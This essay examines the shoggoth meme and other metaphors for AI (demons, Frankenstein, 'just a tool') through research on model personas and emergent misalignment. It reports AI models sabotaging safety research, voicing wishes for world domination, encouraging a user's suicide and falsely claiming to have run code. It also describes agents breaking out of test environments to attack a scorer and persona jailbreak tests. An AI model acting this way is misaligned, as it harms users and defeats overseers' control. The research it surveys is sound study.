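The first link between shoggoths and AI was a joke about a picture. In June 2015, someone posted an image on Reddit made by experimental Google software, later released as DeepDream, that turned ordinary photographs into tangles of dogs, slugs and eyes. A commenter asked whether the software had created a shoggoth. In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (2024), Goujon and Ricci studied 1,271 posts and 630 images about shoggoths and AI, spanning ten years. They found that until December 2022, people made the comparison mainly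 because of how AI-generated images looked.

On December 30, 2022, a Twitter user called @lovetheusers wrote that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and had modified it to be understandable. @TetraspaceWest replied with a Microsoft Paint drawing of two many-eyed monsters, identical except that one wears a smiley-face mask. The bare one is labeled "GPT-3" and the masked one "GPT-3 + RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* records that the reply got 621 likes in a little over two months. A version that Elon Musk posted in February 2023, and later deleted, got 72,000.

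That same month, a user called @anthrupad redrew the monster as a diagram of how developers train a chatbot. The huge body represents the first stage, when the model learns from an enormous amount of text. A human face growing out of it represents training on examples of good answers, and a smiley on the end represents RLHF. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used this version in March to explain the process in a thread that drew nearly 700,000 views. AI workers and enthusiasts put the creature on mugs, badges and soft toys.

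On May 30, 2023, *The New York Times* published an article by technology columnist Kevin Roose about the meme. The opening, which Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) reprints, describes a sticker on the laptop of an AI executive, who called it "the most important meme in A.I."

In February, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told Roose that it wanted to be "free" and "alive". According to Farrell and Shalizi's *Behold the AI shoggoth*, a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". The joke implied that a true self had been waiting behind the mask and wanted to get out, whereas the monster in the original drawing was only strange.

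### One request, with and without the mask

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) use the opening "Once upon a time" to explain how it writes. The model calculates a probability for every word that could come next, including a high probability for "there". A program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In their example, repeating these steps produces a story about a fierce dragon.

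Suppose the text is "Please write me a poem about cats." A base model treats this as the beginning of a document, and a poem is only one possible continuation. The next line could be another exercise if the document is a school worksheet, or a complaint about the last poem if it is a web forum.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic report giving this request to the company's Claude Opus 4.6 without the labels that normally mark a conversation. The model closed a quotation mark and continued with the settings of a Python notebook, as if the request were a line in a programmer's file. Claude Opus 4.6 is a fully trained assistant, but the three researchers say such models write very much like base models outside a conversation.

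Chat software presents the conversation so far as a script, with one part for the user and one for the assistant, and the model continues the assistant's part. In that setting, the most likely continuation of a request for a poem is a poem. Even a base model can roughly do this. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues got helpful answers from one by placing 14 sample conversations before the user's question.

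Developers then make the helpful part more dependable. In supervised training, the model learns to predict answers that people have written or approved. In RLHF, people compare the model's own answers. If they prefer a short, funny poem about cats to a lecture on breeding them, training makes the words of the poem more likely and those of the lecture less likely. After many comparisons, the model is far more likely to answer in one manner than in others. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in January 2023 that if you punish a simulator for simulating bad characters, it ends up simulating only one character, the helpful assistant. Lambert quotes the passage in *What's With the Shoggoths?*

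The meme correctly shows the order of these stages and their proportions, since most of what a model can do comes from the first. The mask is misleading, though, because RLHF adjusts the same connections that hold everything else the model has learned, so it doesn't add a separate part that could be removed. Askell's experiment also shows that a model could already act friendly before RLHF if its prompt called for it.

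### How alien is the model?

Some of language models' behavior is very unlike a person's. Shanahan and Singler note that the chatbots of early 2024 did no computation between messages. When such a chatbot wrote "I often think about human history", it could not have been describing anything like a human habit of thinking. Models capable of advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct.

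But a model trained on human writing also learns to talk about itself as a human would. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Researchers can also find patterns of activity inside a model that appear when it processes text about sarcastic or secretive people. When they strengthen one of these patterns, the assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive too, so the model seems to use the same concepts for the assistant as for the people in its training text.

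Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be lopsided, because patterns learned from human text may be the easiest for researchers to recognize. They explain the strange mistakes by comparing the model to a novelist, whose character may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know any better. This is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to refute, since they can attribute almost any inhuman behavior to a human-like character played badly.

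In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, the linguist Jiří Milička (2024) distinguishes the model, which he calls the substrate, from the entities it simulates. The substrate works nothing like a mind we know, but the entities are often familiar. Someone who calls "the AI" alien should say which of the two they mean.

### How thin is the friendly manner?

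In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a similar case, in which a Claude model trained to cheat on programming tasks sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination.

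A further experiment complicates the case for the meme, even though a small amount of bad training was enough to dislodge the smile. Researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, and these models did not become broadly misaligned. If the training had simply worn away a mask, the wording of the requests should have made little difference. Marks and colleagues explain the result by proposing that training makes the assistant more like whichever character fits the examples. Someone who hides security holes in a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request, perhaps for a class, is just being helpful.

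Miles Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One pattern of activity, which they named the "toxic persona", became stronger in the misaligned versions. Artificially strengthening it increased misbehavior, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. So the misaligned versions had shifted from the helpful assistant toward a kind of villain the model had already learned from its training text.

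In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehavior was broad but varied from question to question. They recorded a model's activity before the narrow training, while it was only processing a test question, and used this to partly predict how badly it would answer that question after the training, so some of the weak spots existed beforehand.

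Researchers can now measure such changes of character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, explains a technique known as persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues developed. They start with a description of a trait, such as "evil", and collect one set of answers that show it and another set that don't. They average the model's internal activity over each set and subtract one average from the other:

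persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Real models have thousands of these values, but suppose there were only two. If they average 5 and 2 in the evil answers and 1 and 2 in the others, the vector for evil is (4, 0). Adding some multiple of that vector while the model is running makes its answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so. Developers can also watch the first value during training for signs that the model's character is changing.

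Anthropic's *Assistant axis* applies a similar method to 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Researchers prompted three freely available models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, to play each role and recorded the models' internal activity. In all three, the biggest difference between roles was how much they resembled the trained assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts, hermits and leviathans at the other. Base versions of some of the models had much the same axis, already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches, so the smiley face did not originate with RLHF.

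The models were also only loosely tied to the assistant persona. In thousands of simulated conversations, they stayed close to it while helping with code, but drifted away when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, Meta's model Llama began presenting itself as a distressed user's romantic companion and eventually encouraged thoughts of suicide. The researchers tried to prevent such drift by holding activity along the axis within its normal range. In a test of 1,100 attempts to elicit harmful answers by giving the models another persona, this roughly halved the rate of harmful responses without making the models less capable.

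These models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may stay in character more reliably. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided harmful content even outside a conversation. When they gave it the opening lines of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text, it always changed the subject. The friendly character is therefore easier to displace than a user might expect, but in some models it affects much more of the model's behavior than the small mask in the drawing suggests.

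### Is there anyone behind the mask?

In March 2023 a LessWrong writer called Robert_AIZI objected that the meme helps people see through the friendly mask but leads them to assume that a single coherent being is wearing it. His post, *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, compares this to a shell game, in which the player keeps guessing which shell hides the ball, and suggests that the model might be "masks all the way down". The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that masks don't compute, so something underneath has to do the acting. That is true, but what lies underneath could be machinery with no wishes. In the comments on the LessWrong version, Robert_AIZI said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a goal that a model works toward whichever character it is playing, like an actor who uses every role to become famous.

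Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", an agent that plays the assistant for inscrutable reasons and might one day stop. At the other is an "operating system" that runs the assistant as a computer runs a simulation and, like the laws of physics, has no goals.

The notebook settings that followed the request for a cat poem count against a strong version of the shoggoth. With no assistant to play, Claude produced dull, fitting text and showed no sign of pursuing anything. The researchers also got an apparent confession from Claude Opus 4 when they started its answer with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that training would give Claude that goal, which the model took from stories about dangerous AI.

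In an experiment with a less comfortable result, the researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads means a probability problem about dice, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just as the coin lands, and the model has to continue writing as the user rather than the assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The bias toward the preferred task persisted across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped. The base model usually gave each side about an even chance.

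So something in the trained model influences its writing even when the assistant isn't speaking. Someone who accepts the shoggoth picture can say that the model itself has acquired preferences. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. Under either explanation, the model's aversion to poisoning people is a preference the assistant would express too.

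A model could also pursue an aim that none of its characters has. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and it learns to switch to whichever persona holds a given user's attention. The system as a whole then works to prolong conversations, even though no persona has that aim and no clever agent is hiding behind them. Marks and colleagues draw this as a small shoggoth turning a carousel of masks. Ordinary commercial training could produce such a system, so it seems a more realistic worry than a hidden mastermind.

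The balance may change as developers do more training of the kind that produced AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned Go without seeing any human games, so its drive to win can't have come from a human character. This kind of training expanded greatly during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that assistants remained just as persona-like, but they didn't measure it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were fixated on the scorer, and that fixation could come from such training or from playing an anxious student.

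### Strange or menacing?

Milička grants that the shoggoth captures language models' ability to take many forms, but he objects that people use it to demean the simulated characters when they should be working out what those characters are. He thinks it appeals mainly to groups who feel threatened by AI. The meme's history doesn't support this very well, since many of the people with the stickers and soft toys were building these systems or following them with enthusiasm. His complaint about demeaning does fit one branch of the meme, the "Shoggoth GF" pictures, though the target there is women. The pictures show the monster as a girlfriend who listens sweetly and manipulates, which Goujon and Ricci read as misogynistic.

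Another objection is that the meme makes language models look menacing because people don't understand them. Goujon and Ricci observe that language models and shoggoths share the trait of being incomprehensible to people. That is a fact about people, but the drawing presents it as a feature of a monster. In *The Octopus Is Back* (2024), the historian Antoinette Burton sees the creature as a stealthy predator and attributes the meme's success to the octopus's otherworldly intelligence and its power to master the ocean floor. In *Shoggoths with Smiley Faces* (2025), a blogger who writes about old pulp magazines reminds AI enthusiasts that "you're supposed to run away from shoggoths" and is baffled by their affection for the creature.

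O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, quotes a passage from Roose's article in which the artist, @TetraspaceWest, says that the shoggoth stands for something that thinks in a way humans don't understand. The comparison did not necessarily imply that a model was evil or sentient. This is a fair answer to people who call the drawing an accusation, but others interpret it more darkly. O'Toole sees creatures "indifferent to the desires and needs of humanity". A commenter on Know Your Meme went further and called the meme an entirely serious warning that humanity was not on track to survive.

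The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi question whether language models are as strange as the shoggoth suggests. They argue that the models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older and which nobody fully understands either. The comparison makes the models seem less exotic, though markets and bureaucracies have done plenty of damage.

Some people now use the word "shoggoth" to distance themselves from chatbots. The team that runs LessWrong says "I asked shoggoth" instead of "I asked Claude" as a reminder that they are dealing with something alien that they don't fundamentally trust, according to a note under the essay on Lovecraft. The writer Colin Fraser, whom Willison (2025) quotes, uses the word to make the models sound less impressive, and comes close to denying that they have minds. "Claude is fake. The Shoggoth is real," he writes, and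 he describes the shoggoth as wanting only to roll weighted dice until the text pleases its raters.

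## What do demons, genies and Frankenstein's monster say about AI?

Demons, genies and Frankenstein's monster are useful to a speaker who has only a few seconds to describe AI risk, because almost everyone already knows what they are, while most people need to have a shoggoth explained to them.

On October 24, 2014, Elon Musk took questions at a conference marking the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk that Musk had joined as an adviser, published the key part of his answer about AI. He guessed that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. He was "increasingly inclined" to want some regulatory oversight, maybe national and international, so that nobody did "something very foolish". Then he said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He added that in the stories, a man with a pentagram and holy water is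 sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out.

Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) adds that Musk called HAL 9000 "a puppy dog" compared with the AI he had in mind, and that he was so lost in thought that the next questioner had to repeat herself. Its headline used the phrase "biggest existential threat". Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) put the demon in its headline and didn't mention regulation until the second-to-last sentence, where Musk's tentative "maybe" became a call for an international regulatory framework.

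The demon image doesn't fit very well with Musk's request for oversight. Governments regulate activities that people can do safely with enough care. In his version of the story no amount of care is enough, so anyone who took the image at face value would want a ban.

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started another AI company, xAI, in 2023. That spring he also called for a six-month pause in training new AI systems, and the economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2023) asked whether he and other modern "Victor Frankensteins" were sincere or "merely jockeying for position".

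Musk's defenders can point out that in June 2014, before the MIT event, he told CNBC he had invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain, to "keep an eye on" a technology with a potentially dangerous outcome. If other people are going to build AI anyway, a worried person may do more good by taking part. Musk also still seems worried. According to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026), he endorsed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development. But his own story undercuts this defense, because the man with the pentagram also thinks he is the right person to handle the demon. Even if Musk is a hypocrite, that doesn't settle whether he was right about the danger.

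### The demon and its summoner

The summoned demon is a hostile power, and the summoner's mistake is overconfidence. The matching technical worry about containment is that developers will put a powerful system in an isolated test environment, limit what it can do, monitor it, and trust these precautions too much. The OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment in July 2026 are a good example, though they showed no hostility.

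Comparing AI to a demon falsely implies that it is hostile. Less obviously, it also implies that developers have no influence over a model's character, because a demon already exists before anyone summons it. Developers do have influence, though imperfect, and much alignment research is about using it better. Someone who thinks of AI as a demon will see only two options, stronger restraints or not building it at all.

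### Wishes granted to the letter

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) compared learning machines to magic that takes its instructions literally. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive.

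He also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), in which a man uses a magic paw to wish for £200. Soon a representative of the factory where his son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering the family £200. Wiener returned to the tale in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book based on lectures he gave two years earlier. He wrote there that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and grants what you ask for instead of what you should have asked for. The writer Samuel Arbesman treats this as an early discussion of AI alignment, which is fair, since it clearly describes what researchers now call outer misalignment.

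King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat. His wish was itself a bad one because it had no exceptions, whereas the man with the paw made a modest, sensible wish for £200, and the harm came from the way the paw fulfilled it. AI developers can make either mistake. A company that rewards a chatbot for sounding convincing has chosen the wrong goal, like Midas. Cutting storage costs is a reasonable goal, but an agent asked to do it may delete the backups.

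The latest use of King Midas as an image of AI risk is *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an excerpt from the AI researcher Toby Walsh's book *God AI* (Walsh, 2026). Live Science published the excerpt on December 5 and summarizes the problem as a poorly thought-out prompt that leads an advanced AI to disastrous results. That summary makes the problem sound like the careless order in popular versions of the paperclip story, and it is open to the same reply, that today's language models are usually good at working out what a person meant.

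The wish stories also suggest that the wisher gets only one chance, whereas developers can test a system and retrain it. Midas did get a second chance, because the god who granted his wish let him wash it off in a river. A larger fault is that the magic in these stories always does what the words say, which leaves out inner misalignment, where a system learns a goal that nobody specified.

Not every genie is literal-minded. Wiener's examples include the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who opens a sealed jar and frees a genie that has sworn to kill him. That genie is much more like Musk's demon than a literal-minded one.

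### The broom and the golem

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water while his master is out, and then finds he doesn't know the spell to stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves go on fetching water until the master comes back and stops them.

Wiener noticed that a spell for stopping the broom might not have saved the sorcerer's apprentice, who could have drowned while looking it up in his master's library. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It may bankrupt its owner with bottles nobody wants before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote this 43 years before the first known description of an AI that makes too many paperclips.

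The matching technical worry is that people will be too slow to intervene. According to a 2015 commentary in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Wiener often named speed as the most basic reason technology escapes our control. In his 1960 essay, he connected this to the problem of wishes, arguing that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", we had better be sure we have given it the right purpose. A bad goal does much less harm when someone can stop the machine and correct the goal.

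The golem is a clay servant from Jewish legend. In the best-known version, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* tells it, Rabbi Judah Löw of Prague brought the golem to life by putting a slip of paper with God's name in its mouth, and took the paper out every Friday evening so that the golem could rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgot, and the golem ran wild until he pulled the paper out. People often use the golem as another example of a creation that nobody can stop, but this version doesn't quite support that, because the off switch worked and the routine for using it failed. The story is a useful warning to companies whose safety plans rely on a person remembering to check something.

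The legend is also more recent than it sounds. Rubin (2013), writing in *The New Atlantis*, notes that trouble controlling the golem is very rare in the early modern stories, and that the familiar Prague version took its full form only in the 20th century. Wiener had this fairly recent version in mind when he called the machine the modern counterpart of the Prague golem. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, used the name more affectionately when he called an early Israeli computer "Golem Aleph", or Golem No. 1.

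Both stories are too reassuring in one respect. The broom and the golem don't resist being stopped, whereas instrumental convergence gives a capable AI a reason to resist. Goethe's story also ends with the master returning and stopping the broom with a spell. A Scientific American article for the 200th anniversary of *Frankenstein* contrasts that ending with Mary Shelley's, in which nobody arrives to stop the killing.

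### The abandoned creature

Shelley's Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and runs away from it in horror. The creature teaches itself to speak by listening to a family through a wall, and turns to murder after everyone it approaches rejects it. In *Thoughts on 'Frankenstein,' AI and the perils of our unfinished creation*, a commentary prompted by Guillermo del Toro's film, Kelly McKinney argues that the scientist's real fault is abandoning the creature, not making it. On this reading, the worry for AI is what happens after release. A developer may stop monitoring a model once it is on sale, or publish it for anyone to download and lose the ability to fix or recall it.

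The monster's grievance makes *Frankenstein* a misleading image of AI risk. Shelley's creature kills because it is lonely and people are cruel to it, which suggests that kindness would have prevented the murders. The usual argument about AI risk doesn't need the AI to feel wronged. Language models may be a partial exception, because they could pick up the role of the wronged creature from books like *Frankenstein*.

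A less famous part of the novel is closer to what researchers worry about. The creature asks for a female companion, and Victor starts making one but tears her apart. He reasons that she might refuse to honor a bargain made before she existed, and the two might have children who would threaten humanity. He can't be sure that a new mind will accept terms set in advance, and he couldn't undo his mistake once the creatures started to multiply.

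### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

In September 2026, US Vice President JD Vance responded on the *All-In Podcast* to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes him at length. He asked why people at the frontier of AI were throwing up their hands, saying "we've built Frankenstein" and proposing "a one-world governance structure." "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told them. If it was too late to stop, he said, they should build defenses and share them. He complained that Anthropic's newest models had produced a hacking tool, while companies desperate to defend themselves against it couldn't get access.

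Vance attributed the view that AI was Frankenstein's monster to the executives and did not state it as his own. He used it to reject their request for regulation. The headline of CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) nevertheless describes him as warning of "Frankenstein", while the headline of Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026) describes him as telling Americans that they "should not be scared". Sunil also reports that Vance called the companies' push for regulation a "Trojan horse", though on the podcast he accepted that Amodei was sincere. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), Galbraith calls the performance a "half-skeptical act".

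Vance has a point, since a company that believes its own warnings should explain why it keeps going. The usual explanation is that if one company stops, its rivals will carry on. According to Skai.gr's *Τζέι Ντι Βανς σε εταιρείες για ΑΙ* (2026), a Greek report on the remarks, Amodei had asked Washington to coordinate controls on AI, even with China. Victor Frankenstein had no rivals, so his project ended when he destroyed the second creature. "Stop" sounds like a complete answer in his story, but it is incomplete when several companies are in a race.

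### When the demon is not a metaphor

Some religious people believe that demons exist, so they may not hear Musk's line as a metaphor. Vance, who is Catholic, came close to using such language literally in an interview with the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford, a couple of weeks before his Frankenstein remarks. Lotz (2026), in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, reports that Vance sensed such an energy around some AI companies. He mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, possibly the funeral that fans held for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2025, and said there were "dark spiritual things going on there". Using AI for marital advice struck him as "kind of satanic".

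He was talking about what people do with AI, and he didn't say that a demon was inside the software. Critics told Musk that a computer program feels no malice, but that wouldn't persuade someone who does believe a demon is inside it. They would attribute the malice to the demon, and no test of the program could rule that out. Vance's complaint about the funeral is easier to discuss, because many nonreligious people also think it unwise to treat a chatbot as a person who has died.

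### Who gets the blame?

In *Have we lost control over AI?*, the Spanish economist and former minister Alberto Garzón (2026) calls Frankenstein's monster "a convenient story, one that distracts us from the doctor". He finds it odd that the people announcing that AI may kill everyone also have the greatest financial incentive to keep developing it. In his view, talk of outlandish deaths draws attention away from lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few companies and the environmental damage from data centers. Supernatural stories lend themselves to this because a demon simply appears, which leaves out the company that decides to train a model and pays for it.

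All these stories blame the person who started the trouble. The summoner is arrogant, Midas is greedy, the apprentice shows off, and Shelley named her novel after the doctor. But this only partly defends how people use the stories. Most people now think Frankenstein is the monster's name, and Vance used it that way even while he was blaming the makers. The stories also blame one foolish person and include no investors or competitors, so they offer little help in dividing responsibility among the many people behind an AI system.

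Other critics object to the idea that an AI can turn on its makers at all. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra on the systems that broke out of their test environments. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," said Misra, who blamed extremely lax security. That is a good answer to the fear that AI is like a demon, but it is much less reassuring about the danger Wiener described, because his bottle factory also did exactly what its owner had programmed it to do.

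## Is AI "just a tool"?

People who find images of demons and monsters misleading often reply that AI is just a tool. This can mean at least four things: that AI has no goals of its own, that it does nothing until somebody uses it, that it is neither good nor bad in itself, and that whoever uses it is responsible for the results. All four are true of a hammer, but only some might be true of an AI system, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

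### Who says it, and what they mean

In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Margaryan, who studies digitalization at Copenhagen Business School, argues that the goals always belong to the person using the machine. An agent, according to the paper, acts with forethought and intention, regulates itself and reflects on what it does, and machines are "currently not capable of" this.

Ruba Borno, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, compares AI to sports equipment. After a fiberglass pole replaced the metal one in 1961, athletes broke the pole vault record 19 times in a decade. Borno (2026) writes in *No, AI is not your employee* that "none of these technologies competed" and that records are never set "by the tools themselves". A pole does nothing until an athlete picks it up. Borno wants companies to stop asking how many people AI can replace, which is good advice for many of them. Borno's employer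 also sells AI, which is easier to sell to a nervous workforce as a tool than as a competitor.

It is harder to find a prominent person who says outright that AI is morally neutral. Pope Leo XIV comes close in *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference* (2025), which repeats Pope Francis's description of AI as "above all else a tool" and adds that tools draw "much of their ethical force" from the intentions of the people who use them. But "much of" leaves room for other sources of ethical force, and the message also mentions AI's "inherently ethical dimension". People who quote only the word "tool" leave out both qualifications.

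In *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More* (2026), the theologian Christopher Reilly reads Leo as also reminding us that human beings are morally responsible for how technology is designed and used. The usual version of this claim mentions only use. Including design matters a great deal because it extends responsibility to the company that built the system.

### What the word protects

The best argument for calling AI a tool is that it reminds us of the people whose writing AI draws on. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *The New Yorker* in 2023 that the most practical way to think of AI is as "a tool, not a creature". He described GPT-4 as something like a much larger Wikipedia whose contents are combined using statistics. Anyone who treats its answers as the work of a new mind will forget those people, and Lanier thinks some of them deserve credit or payment.

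The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies, and prefer to talk about automation. This habit is useful because "AI rejected her loan application" doesn't mention the bank, while "The bank automated its loan decisions" prompts a reader to ask why the bank did so and who checks the results.

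Calling AI a "tool" also guards against treating software as a person. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that it is harmless to say your phone thinks you're in the car park, because nobody tries to reason with the phone. People do reason with chatbots, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the resulting mistake "linguistic pareidolia". People see a mind behind any text that reads as if a person wrote it, just as they see faces in clouds, and knowing that a computer produced the text may not stop them.

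This is a good reason to be careful, and it applies as much to someone frightened by a chatbot as to someone in love with one. It doesn't show that the systems lack any particular ability. Freire and colleagues say that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be right. Shanahan was writing in 2022 about simple question-answering programs, and he did not rule out that words like "belief" might apply to some later system built on a language model.

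### The parrot and the market

Critics of AI hype also call language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the term in a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. They argued that a language model joins words according to how often they go together in its training text, "without any reference to meaning".

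That was only one part of the original paper's criticism, as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The original paper also discussed the size of the models, where their training text comes from, and the harm that human-sounding text can do. People then took the phrase out of context and used it as a complete account of what AI is.

The phrase is right about the first stage of training, but the products people use have more parts. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix some software. The model predicts a command, another program runs it, and the resulting error message is added to the text the model uses to make its next prediction. Each step is still a prediction, but Lin notes that the whole loop can work as "a decision-making controller". The computer's response also gives the system a way to find out that it was wrong, which a parrot doesn't have.

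The parrot comparison has aged badly in another way. If the model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis was only stitching words together, then stitching words together can achieve far more than the comparison suggests.

The other description comes from a 2025 article in *Science* by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, which calls large AI models "cultural and social technologies". In their view, the models give people a new way to use what other people have learned, as writing, markets and bureaucracies did earlier. A language model condenses what many authors wrote, much as a price condenses what many buyers and sellers know. They think it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents.

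Comparing AI models to markets and bureaucracies is a better explanation of why the models are useful than comparing them to parrots, and it leads to sensible questions about who controls them. But it gives little support to the idea that AI is just a tool, because nobody controls a market the way a person controls a tool. Markets crash when no trader wants them to, and a bureaucracy can pursue a target that none of its officials would defend. The comparison also fits an agent connected to a company's computers less well than it fits a model that only answers questions.

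### From 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent

If AI only helps people work, it should do badly when nobody is there to help it. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, measures how well AI completes projects on its own. It contains 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

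An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By the following summer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for the newest version. If each figure covers all 240 projects, the number of successes rose from 6 to about 99 in 13 months.

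Part of the increase came from a better setup. For the summer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of at least $50 per project. A second agent, playing a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and returned the work for revision until it approved the result or the budget ran out. So the figures measure models and their equipment together, which is also how companies use them.

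The test has limits that favor the AI agents. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required physical work or dealing with other people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. An architect, for example, has to persuade a client that the bathroom won't fit where the client wants it. Even with these limits, the agents fail on most projects, scoring 41.3 percent.

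Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the pole vault analogy, in which AI is the pole and a person is the athlete. The index compares AI with people, and AI now does at least as well in about four in ten comparisons. Borno's article has a similar difficulty, because it grants that managers can borrow from "how you manage high-agency people" when they oversee autonomous systems, and a pole has no agency.

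### Which of the four claims survive?

**"It has no goals of its own."** This is doubtful for agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to learn about the scorer, which nobody had asked them to do. They planned ahead and changed their methods when something failed, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. Margaryan could answer that they had no real intentions, but they showed at least the outward signs of most of the abilities in Margaryan's definition.

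Freire and colleagues suggest a middle category, the "agentic tool", which pursues goals that people specify and has some freedom in how it does so, but has no human-like motives or moral responsibility. The term fits an agent that designs a ring for a client well. It fits the July agents less well, because the goal they pursued was not the one people had specified. The claim that AI has no goals of its own is defensible if "goals of its own" means conscious wishes, but a system can break into a server without having any.

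**"It does nothing until somebody uses it."** This is still true, and a person started every one of those agents. But an agent may continue for a day after that, unlike a pole, which stops when the athlete lets go. Anthropic reports that its newest model spent 30 hours turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Agents can also give each other work, as they did in July. After starting an agent, a person may therefore make no further decisions before the damage is done.

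**"It is neither good nor bad in itself."** This isn't true of the assistants that companies sell. A knife cuts whatever its owner puts under it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't continue a recipe for anthrax. Its developers trained it to refuse, and developers could train another model to flatter lonely people to keep them paying. Margaryan doesn't believe tools are neutral either, and warns that the logic built into AI may exploit our attention and reduce our independence.

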